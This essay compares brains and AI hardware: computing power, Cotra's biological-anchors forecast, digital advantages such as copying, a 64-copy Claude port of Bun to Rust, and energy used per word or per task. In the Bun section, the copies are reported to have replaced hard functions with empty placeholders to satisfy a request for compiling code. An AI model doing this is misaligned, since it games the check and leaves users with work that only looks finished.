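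For vision, the human total is larger. By Moravec's figures, each eye sends the brain about 10 million detections of edges or motion per second. Two eyes open for two-thirds of a billion seconds would send about 1.3 × 10^16, more than 100 times the number of tokens in NVIDIA's example. Much of that is repetition, since the view changes little from one moment to the next, and a token carries more information than a single detection. Even so, a person has had far more practice at seeing and moving than a word count suggests.

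Sight probably doesn't explain why children need so few words to learn a language, since people blind from birth also learn to talk and reason. So the gap in data efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of data) looks real for language.

The brain's size may explain some of that gap. NVIDIA's example model has 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), and the brain has 10 to 100 times as many synapses. The model would be trained on about ten tokens per parameter, whereas a 30-year-old has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Nobody has trained an artificial network with so many parameters on so little experience.

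The brain can manage this because it is sparse, with only a small part active at once. At 0.7 spikes per second, fewer than 1% of neurons fire in any given hundredth of a second. An ordinary "dense" network uses all its weights for every token, but NVIDIA's example is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them and so gains a little of the brain's efficiency.

Erdil suggests that much of the brain's algorithmic advantage may come from training a very large network with limited data and computation. If he is right, the advantage is partly one of memory, where accelerators remain furthest behind the brain. Machines might then close some of the gap with larger, sparser networks, without a fundamentally better way to learn.

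### Turning the brain into a date

Cotra (2020) made the best-known forecast based on these comparisons in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI). She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She started with a brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a model built with 2020 designs would need ten times as much. That gives 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks, she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. She then used this formula:

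Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from studies of how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This may be about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but it could be years for a model learning a skill whose results take years to appear.

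Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Varying it changes her estimate from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Even the lowest estimate implies 10^15 subjective seconds of training, a million times what a person experiences by age 30. In her main estimates, she therefore assumes that machines learn from data far less efficiently than people do.

She also considered other ways to define the computation that "trained" a brain. Each definition is an anchor, which she weighted by how plausible she found it. The table uses the medians and weights in Epoch AI's summary of her report.

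| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback over weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
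| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of about 2050, with roughly an 8% chance by 2030.

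Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, traces the largest error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make each FLOP about 30% more useful every year, but later data from Epoch AI showed a gain of about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and assumed slower progress than it found, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a model that doesn't exist yet. More computation and better algorithms together made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold per year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected.

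At the faster rate, the estimate of the brain's computing power makes little difference to the date. If Cotra's figure for the brain were ten times too low, F and P would both rise tenfold. Training would then take about 100 times more computation, assuming data needs grow roughly in line with parameters. Growth of 10.7-fold per year would make up for that in two years.

If algorithms improved threefold per year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training was worth about 10^29 FLOP by 2020 standards, ten times the lifetime anchor's median. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far, which supports Cotra's decision to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. The short-horizon anchor was still nearly 1,000 times higher than Grok 4's total, a gap that would take about three years to close at the faster rate.

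In 2025, John Crox put the newer growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which moved its predicted date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new date matches current opinion. It may be right, but matching current opinion doesn't test the method.

Cotra also had little evidence for one of her central inputs, the estimate that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she had reached it by comparing artificial devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are very weak evidence about the learning algorithms of 2020.

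Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting bounds. Hardware parity can likewise help bound a forecast. Once affordable machines fall within the plausible range of the brain's computing power, a forecaster has little reason to expect a long wait for faster chips. The brain also shows that a system can learn what people know with perhaps 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, but engineers may not find such a system soon.

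Parity in computing power is no guide to which abilities computers will gain first, because the same FLOP/s figure covers everything a brain does. Cotra listed jobs that short-horizon networks could probably do, including customer service and research assistance, but also factory work such as tying knots, gluing and folding. Her estimates of computation gave no reason to expect the desk jobs to come first.

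## What advantages does silicon have over neurons?

A FLOP/s figure measures how much arithmetic a system does, but not how the system does it. The brain uses trillions of slow synapses acting at once, while a chip has far fewer arithmetic units that each act much faster. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds could have over human ones, five in hardware and five in software. The list, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, describes what machines could gain in principle, and current machines benefit much more from some items than from others.

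### Fast switches, slower thoughts

The first advantage Bostrom gives is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, or 2 billion steps per second, ten million times faster. Anything the brain does in under a second therefore can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once, but that doesn't help with calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Even a pocket calculator easily beats a person at those.

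*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that much of this speed gap could carry over to thinking. Even if a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The 1,000 operations cover only the signal a neuron sends, not the computation that determines whether it fires, but the page gives reasons to expect that this computation wouldn't add many sequential steps.

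The argument is about what physics allows. It assumes a machine with enough circuits to run every neuron at once, and nobody has built one. Today's accelerators have to fetch a network's weights from memory, which limits how fast a language model runs.

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, a fairly small model with 10 gigabytes of weights has to read all of those weights from memory. An H100 serving a single user has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the model can write at most 335 tokens per second, unless it uses a method that guesses several tokens ahead. A person speaking at 200 words per minute produces about 6.7 tokens per second. The model is therefore up to 50 times faster than speech, which is a big advantage but far less than ten million times. In the time the model takes to write one token,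 a 2 GHz processor goes through about 6 million steps.

Bigger models need bigger machines to reach such speeds. NVIDIA's example model of 10 trillion parameters would take up 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A rack of 72 Rubins could read the whole model 140 times per second, which would produce text at 21 times the speed of speech. The actual speed could be higher, because the model uses only some of its weights for each token, or lower, because the chips have to wait for one another. Operators who batch requests to save money also make each user wait longer between tokens.

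Language models read much faster than they write because all the words of a document are there from the start, so the chip can process them together. This is how models can read so much faster than people.

Tokens are only a rough measure of thinking, because a model may write thousands of them while working out an answer, and people do some of their thinking without words. But even a small advantage in speed adds up. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind that ran 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than a month every year.

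### Ten bits per second

Speech is a fair standard for human speed because people are about as slow at everything else, even though the brain handles trillions of synaptic events per second. Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and found that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

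A skilled typist types 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits of information per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters. Estimates for other activities are similar.

| Activity | Performance | Bits per second |
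|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Estimates of human information rates are higher for some tasks than for typing, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between behaviour and the senses. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times as much as a typist's fingers. Even a single neuron in the cortex can send about 10 bits per second. Nobody can fully explain the gap, but part of the reason is that people think about one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider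 possible lines of play one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage.

The figure of 10 bits per second depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist interviewed by Zimmer (2024) for *The New York Times*, found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. But he objected that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, which he thought would make the rate "vastly higher". The figure is therefore reasonable for desk work but probably too low for physical work such as waiting tables.

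By the typist's standard of one bit per character, the small model on an H100 could write at about 840 bits per second. The bit rate measures how fast people deliver decisions and doesn't show how hard those decisions are to make. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves conveys only five bits, but finding the best move can take a great deal of computation. Zheng and Meister's prediction that machines will excel at every task people now do therefore doesn't follow from computing power doubling every two years.

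### Distance and size

Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most, while optical links between processors carry them at close to the speed of light, 300 million metres per second. Bostrom uses these speeds to calculate how large a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal travels 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available for each direction, so a biological brain could be no wider than that, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres if it were a sphere. A machine that communicated at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

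Signals travel much faster in a computer than in a brain, but they are slower relative to the speed of the computer's own parts. If a neuron fires 200 times per second, a nerve signal can travel 0.6 metres between one spike and the next, several times the width of a human head. Light travels only 15 centimetres between two steps of a 2 GHz processor. This limits the size of fast machines. A planet-sized machine could share information a hundred times per second, but one that needed to do so a hundred thousand times per second could be no more than 1.5 kilometres across. Designers therefore can't get the full benefit of both size and speed.

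A more practical advantage is that a computer can have more parts than a brain. It can fill a warehouse and connect by cable to more machines elsewhere. The human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Bostrom suggests that small changes in volume and wiring account for most of the difference in what the two species have achieved. Wiring must matter a lot, since a sperm whale's brain is five times larger than a person's.

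### Storage and reliability

Bostrom also expects machines to store more than brains. They already do in the short term, since people can hold only four or five items in mind at once, while a language model can draw on tens of thousands of words. For long-term storage, the comparison depends on whether one counts capacity or contents. An accelerator's memory is far smaller than the estimated capacity of the brain's synapses, but a person may use very little of that capacity. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Even with the genome added, this would fit on a cheap memory stick. Bostrom cites an older, lower estimate of about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

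If these figures are right, machines passed people in stored knowledge long ago, and the brain's much larger capacity mostly reflects wasteful storage. But the calculation assumes that everything people learn passes through the 10-bit bottleneck. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with experiments on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to edges that covered 40 degrees of orientation rather than 180, a change that contains only about two bits of information. This is a good argument about simple visual statistics but much weaker evidence about skills such as walking or catching a ball, which people learn without being able to put them into words.

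The last hardware advantage is reliability. Neurons are noisier than transistors, and Bostrom reasons that the brain must use several of them to do what one reliable part could do. Zheng and Meister doubt this because a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, and each point in the visual field has just one retinal neuron of each type, with very little overlap. If other parts of the brain have as little redundancy, reliable parts would give a machine less of an advantage than Bostrom expected. His point about endurance is less open to doubt. People tire after a few hours of work and decline after some decades, while a program runs as well in its thousandth hour as in its first and can restart on another computer if its own breaks.

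### Knowledge that outlives its hardware

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Hinton (2023) traces the most important software advantages to the choice to make digital chips so precisely that the same program gives the same results on any of them. This precision takes a lot of energy, but it makes a trained model "immortal", since its weights can move to new hardware when the old hardware fails.

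Analogue hardware, the alternative to digital hardware, computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. No two analogue devices are exactly alike, and a network that learned to exploit one device's quirks could run on very little power. But its weights would be useless on any other device, so its knowledge would be "mortal", meaning it would be lost when the hardware failed. A newer device could learn only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. He adds that backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, scales far better than any method yet found for analogue hardware.

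No synapse in one brain corresponds exactly to a synapse in another, so people can't copy knowledge directly and have to teach each other through behaviour, mostly speech. At 10 bits per second, passing on 10 gigabytes would take about 250 years, while an H100 GPU reads that much from its memory in 3 milliseconds.

Identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn. Suppose two copies both have a certain weight at 0.80 and train on different data. Training would raise the weight by 0.03 in one copy and by 0.01 in the other. The system averages the two changes and sets the weight to 0.82 in both, so each copy benefits from data it never processed. According to Hinton, this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Pooling lets the copies learn from more data, but it doesn't make them learn more from each example.

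Copies of most AI models now in use pool their weight changes during training, but a finished model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Copies on the same job therefore have to share what they find out by writing it down, as people do, whereas Bostrom imagined a billion copies that update one another every hour.

Even without such updates, copying is a great advantage. Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing productive work, and that raising a child to 18 in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 by a 2010 estimate. Another copy of a trained model needs only the hardware to run it.

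Digital minds are also easier to change than brains. Someone could make thousands of copies of a program, alter each one differently, test them all and delete those that got worse, which nobody could do with people. Improvements can be very large. Performance on one production-planning benchmark improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, and Sotala attributes a factor of about 1,000 to better hardware and 43,000 to better algorithms. But it is hard to know what to change, and a mind that rewrote itself would first need to understand its own design.

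### Sixty-four copies, eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of copying in practice. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept occurring in Bun. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Using an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, he had a working Rust version in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

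Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. Together they wrote up to 1,300 lines per minute. None of the code worked at first, and at one stage there were about 16,000 compiler errors to divide among the copies. The finished version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms it supports. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

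The speed came from running many copies at once, not from any one of them thinking fast. The job took 690 million tokens of output. If 64 copies ran for the full 11 days, each averaged about 11 tokens per second, less than twice the speed of speech, because they spent much of the time reading code and waiting for compilers and tests. Together they would have worked nearly 17,000 hours, compared with around 6,000 hours for three engineers in a year. So by Sumner's estimate, each copy got less done per hour than an engineer would have. But he could start 64 equally skilled copies at once, and they worked through the night.

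Sumner still had to manage his identical copies, although Bostrom had expected a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid the coordination problems of human groups. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, the copies were interfering with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, copies began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He added one rule to the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Changing the habits of 64 people would probably take much longer.

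Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source. Some of his account has outside support. The programmer Willison (2026) searched his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the version number of a Bun version that hadn't been released yet. This fits Sumner's claim that the tool already runs on the Rust version. His figure of a year of work by three engineers is still a guess.

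Translation also suits this way of working unusually well. The old program defined what every part of the new one should do, the work could be divided by file, and a test suite with over a million checks could check whether the result worked. Gergely stresses in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such projects need an engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will go. The port is strong evidence that copies can do a large, well-defined job quickly, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun.

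### Shared mistakes and work that won't divide

Identical copies are worse at catching each other's mistakes than different people are. Suppose a reviewer misses one bug in ten. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, only one bug in a hundred will get past both of them. If they have identical blind spots, the second finds nothing the first missed, and one bug in ten still gets through.

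The Bun port had 19 known regressions, faults that weren't in the old version. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction placed inside a check, but Rust left the whole check, including the instruction, out of the finished program. One would expect copies to share this sort of error, though human translators might easily have made it too. Sumner reduced the problem by showing reviewers only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and telling them to assume it was wrong. The reviewers caught many bugs, so copies with different information and instructions don't share every mistake.

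Copies also can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of a job can be divided, 64 copies finish it about nine times faster than one copy, and a million copies just under ten times faster. Sotala cites a partial answer to this limit from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems, in which the part that can be divided grows while the rest stays about the same.

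AI companies are already running into this limit. According to the technology news site The Decoder, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But it calculates that coding agents have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to limit progress too.

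Some writers have imagined a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and then design the next generation even sooner. Sotala accepts that this could happen, but only until it reached a limit such as the time needed to build the computers.

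## Does a chip use more energy than a brain for the same work?

A language model uses less energy per word than a human brain when it serves hundreds of people at once, but more when it serves one person. The answer also changes if one compares the energy used for single operations, finished jobs or training.

A fair comparison of a chip and a brain has to divide the energy each uses by the amount of work it does. Power ratings alone don't show which is more efficient, though people often take the fact that an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a brain about 20 as proof that brains are. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) cites earlier work for the claim that brains need orders of magnitude less power than the most capable AI models for comparable intelligence. It proposes dividing a system's power by a weighted score for how well the system does a set of tasks. This measure accounts for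 the quality of the work but not the quantity, because the score for each task can't go above 1. A server that answers 500 people correctly therefore scores no higher than one that answers a single person correctly.

### Six joules per word

The obvious unit of work for writing and talking is the word. A brain uses 20 joules per second, and a person in conversation speaks about 200 words per minute, or 3.3 per second. That comes to 6 joules per word, and between 4 and 12 at most rates of speech.

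Olin-Ammentorp compared this with the energy use of 12 language models running on H100s and newer NVIDIA chips, using public measurements from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) and counting two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

More recently, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Where Do the Joules Go?*) ran Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on a B200, the generation of NVIDIA chip between the H100 and Rubin. With up to 512 conversations in progress at once, the chip used 0.151 joules per token, or 0.3 joules per word, which is a twentieth of the brain's figure. They measured only the GPU, which they say accounts for 50% to 70% of a data centre's energy, so the total may be twice as high, which would still be only a tenth of the brain's figure.

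Olin-Ammentorp counts all the energy a speaker's brain uses, including for seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive, because a brain can't switch these functions off. However, speed of speech is a poor measure of serious writing. Someone who writes 500 careful words in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. Models also use more energy on harder work, since they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen 3 32B wrote 7,035 tokens on average and used 2,192 joules, compared with 95 joules for a reply in ordinary conversation. If the final answer were 200 words long, the model would use 11 joules per word. A person would have to answer such a question in less than 110 seconds for their brain to use less energy than the model.

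### Why the number of users matters

These low figures depend on batching, because reading a model's weights from memory takes the same energy whether the chip then uses them for one person or for hundreds. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b

Here b is the batch size, the number of requests the chip processes together. The constant k is the energy the chip spends once per step, mostly to read the weights, and m is the extra energy for each request in the batch. The energy per token is therefore m + k/b. As the batch grows, each request's share of k shrinks, but the energy per token never falls below m.

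Chung and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B, in conversation, used 0.209 joules per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 at 512. Solving for the two constants with these figures gives k = 9.9 joules and m = 0.13 joules.

| Batch size | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 0.209 (measured) | 0.42 |
| 512 | 0.151 (measured) | 0.30 |

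The top three rows are extrapolations, but a separate calculation gives a similar value for k. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 64 gigabytes. A B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second and draws about a kilowatt, so reading the whole model takes 8 milliseconds and about 8 joules.

By this formula, a model with one user needs about three times as much energy per word as a brain. It needs four users to get below 6 joules per word, or about eight if the rest of the data centre doubles the energy use.

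In measurements of a whole server, serving one request at a time raised the energy used per word even more. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B, a slightly smaller model, on a machine with two NVIDIA workstation-class GPUs and recorded the power drawn by the entire machine, including its processors, fans and power supplies. With one maths problem at a time, the server used 29.8 joules per token, or 60 joules per word, ten times the brain's figure. With about 20 conversations in parallel, it used 0.92 joules per token, or 1.8 joules per word, less than a third of the brain's figure. The GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of the energy, so studies that measure GPUs alone miss nearly half.

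A brain reaches its 6 joules with a batch size of one, because each synapse already holds the weight it applies. So brains keep an advantage wherever a machine handles one request at a time, as when a model runs on one person's computer or inside a robot. Even in a data centre, memory limits how many users can share a chip. The chip has to store the text of every conversation in progress, and with the long answers to science questions, Qwen 3 32B had room for only 128 at once. In another of Chung and colleagues' tests, a single H100 could fit only 64 requests alongside the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS. Adding a second H100 provided enough memory for 2,048, which cut the lowest energy per token by 68%.

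### Operations per joule

Comparing operations instead of words gives a different result. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic events per second by 20 watts, which gives 3.5 trillion to 35 trillion events per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators in his survey perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers come close to that figure or exceed it. Based on the peak ratings given earlier, an H100 performs 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule and a Rubin about 7 trillion, which is within the brain's range.

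In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a preprint on how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support, Sharma (2026) by contrast puts the brain roughly 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead of chips in energy efficiency. He assumes that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which at 20 watts is 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion FLOP per joule. He assumes 1 trillion FLOP per joule for chips, which makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times more efficient.

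Much of the disagreement comes from estimates of the brain's computing speed. Sharma's figures are 14 to 140 times higher than Olin-Ammentorp's. He says his low figure counts only signals crossing synapses, but it is above the top of Olin-Ammentorp's range for the same thing. His high figure adds slower chemical signalling and computation in the dendrites. Carlsmith's work showed that researchers don't know how much of that activity a machine would need to reproduce.

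The two also treat chips differently. Sharma's table lists peak ratings for the B200 of about 20 trillion FLOP per joule with 8-bit numbers and 40 trillion with 4-bit numbers, both assuming the shortcut for networks with many zeros. He uses 1 trillion instead, to allow for time spent moving data, for cooling and for idle circuits. With his lowest figure for the brain, replacing that 1 trillion with the best peak rating cuts the brain's lead from a factor of 50 to 1.25.

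Chung and colleagues measured Qwen 3 32B using 0.151 joules per token. The model uses all 32 billion weights for every token, so it applies 212 billion weights per joule. At two FLOPs per weight, that is about 0.4 trillion FLOP per joule, less than half of what Sharma assumed, even though the measurement counts only the GPU's energy. Sharma was right that working chips fall far short of their ratings, but his range for the brain is much less certain than a count of synaptic events. If synaptic events are compared with weights applied, the brain is about 17 to 165 times more efficient than the model in use.

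The model uses about a twentieth of the brain's energy per word, even though each of its operations takes more energy, because it performs far fewer of them. At 6 joules per word, a brain goes through 21 trillion to 210 trillion synaptic events for each word its owner speaks. The model applies 64 billion weights per word, several hundred to several thousand times fewer. Some of the brain's extra activity has nothing to do with language, and some may support abilities that the model lacks. If a model needed as many operations per word as a brain to match a person fully, today's chips would use more energy per word than the brain does.

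A model can also use less energy if only some of its weights are active for each token. Chung and colleagues found that the dense 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts version with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

### From a question to a finished job

People usually want a model to answer a question or fix a program, and the energy per token is a poor guide to how much energy that takes. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows that longer outputs can lower the energy per token while raising the energy for the whole request. In Luo and colleagues' maths tests, letting the model reason at length left the energy per token unchanged but raised the energy per competition problem from 178 to 313 kilojoules, because the model wrote 75%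 more.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, including idle machines and the data centre's overheads. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, long enough to speak 144 words. Google also reported that the figure had fallen 33-fold in a year. Google took the measurements on its own systems, and a median gives little information about the longest and most energy-intensive requests.

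Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to plan, use tools and check results, use far more energy. Luo and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether a program can fix reported faults in real software. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kilowatt-hours), as much as a brain uses in 42 hours. Running alone on the server, the agent used 58 joules per output token, 63 times as much as the same server used when handling many conversations at once. The text the agent processed grew with every step, and the GPUs were nearly idle while it ran commands and tests.

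That test was close to a worst case. If many agents had shared the server, and batching had cut their energy use by as much as it did for the single maths problems, each task would have taken about 92 kilojoules, which a brain uses in 77 minutes. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, since running tests also takes energy.

Smaller systems can use far less. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a sparse 30-billion-parameter coding model, with about 3 billion parameters active, on consumer hardware. A failed attempt at a SWE-bench task used about 3 watt-hours, or 10.8 kilojoules. If such an attempt took nine minutes, near the longest reported, the computer drew about 20 watts, the same as a brain.

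Failures matter to the comparison because somebody has to pay for them. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, propose dividing the total energy of all attempts by the number of correct results:

Energy per success = energy per task attempted / share of tasks that succeed

In one run, an agent needed three attempts at a logic problem. The attempts used 487 joules in total, of which the successful one used 159. The average energy per model call was 23 joules, a figure that doesn't show that any attempts failed. Across the retry experiments, each failed attempt used about as much energy as a successful one. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of their 50 tasks the agent solved. If it solved half, it used about 6,000 kilojoules per solved task.

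An agent isn't always worth its extra energy. In 41 of Panigrahy and colleagues' 45 comparisons, an agent used more energy per correct result than a single call to the same model, in one case 51 times more. The four exceptions all involved a calculation that the model usually got wrong by itself but the agent passed to a calculator. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) likewise found that more complex set-ups generally used more energy in software tasks. Set-ups with several agents didn't use the least energy in any of its 15 combinations of task and hardware.

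Outsiders have to estimate the energy use of the large commercial models that programmers use most. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, applied published estimates of energy per token to his own records of using Anthropic's Claude Code and got about 41 watt-hours for a median session. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, puts his median session at about 600 watt-hours, with a range of 250 to 1,200. Hausfather's sessions were much longer, with over a hundred model calls compared with Couch's 24. Both knew how many tokens they had used but had to assume the energy per token, because Anthropic hasn't published it.

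Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours of electricity. About 0.4% of the tokens were new text and code. Dividing the total energy by those tokens gives 48 joules per token, close to Luo and colleagues' figure of 58 for an agent with a server to itself. At two tokens per word, that is 96 joules per word, 16 times the brain's figure for speech.

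### Brain, body or whole person

All these comparisons count only the energy used by a person's brain, which can't work without a body. An adult's whole body uses about 100 watts on average, and counting all of it raises the energy per spoken word from 6 joules to 30. Hausfather's use of Claude Code averages 3 kilowatt-hours per day, which is about six times what his brain uses but only 25% more than the 2.4 kilowatt-hours his whole body uses.

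A broader count includes heating, transport and everything else that sustains a person. Sharma puts the world's energy consumption at 2 × 10^13 watts, or about 2,500 watts for each of 8.1 billion people. The table shows how long the energy used for each machine task would last a person under the three ways of counting.

| Machine task | Energy | Brain, 20 W | Body, 100 W | Share of world energy, 2,500 W |
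|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.86 kJ | 43 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Science question, Qwen 3 32B (GPU only) | 2.2 kJ | 110 seconds | 22 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Failed coding attempt in *AgentStop* | 10.8 kJ | 9 minutes | 108 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Median Claude Code session, Couch | 148 kJ | 2 hours | 25 minutes | 1 minute |
| Median Claude Code session, The Climate Brink | 2,160 kJ | 30 hours | 6 hours | 14 minutes |
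| Coding task on an unshared server, Luo and colleagues | 2,989 kJ | 42 hours | 8 hours | 20 minutes |

The last column somewhat favors machines because it compares the electricity they use with all the fuel people use, and power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat.

Which column to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. For brains and chips as computing hardware, the fair comparison is between a GPU's energy use and the brain's 20 watts. A data centre's total should be compared with the body's 100 watts, since the body supplies the brain with power and cooling. On that basis, chatbots with many users are efficient, while long agent runs can use as much energy as a person does in a working day.

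Neither column shows whether handing a job to a machine saves energy. A person who delegates a task still eats and heats a home, so the machine's electricity adds to the energy that person already uses. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* mentions a 2024 study in which AI emitted up to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page than human writers. Such ratios depend on how much of the writer's total energy use is counted towards the page. In an hour of writing, the brain uses 72 kilojoules and the whole body 360, while the world average for all energy use per person is 9,000. An employer who needs fewer offices and commuters may save some of the 9,000, but the body's 360 is saved only if there are fewer people.

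### Training and who shares it

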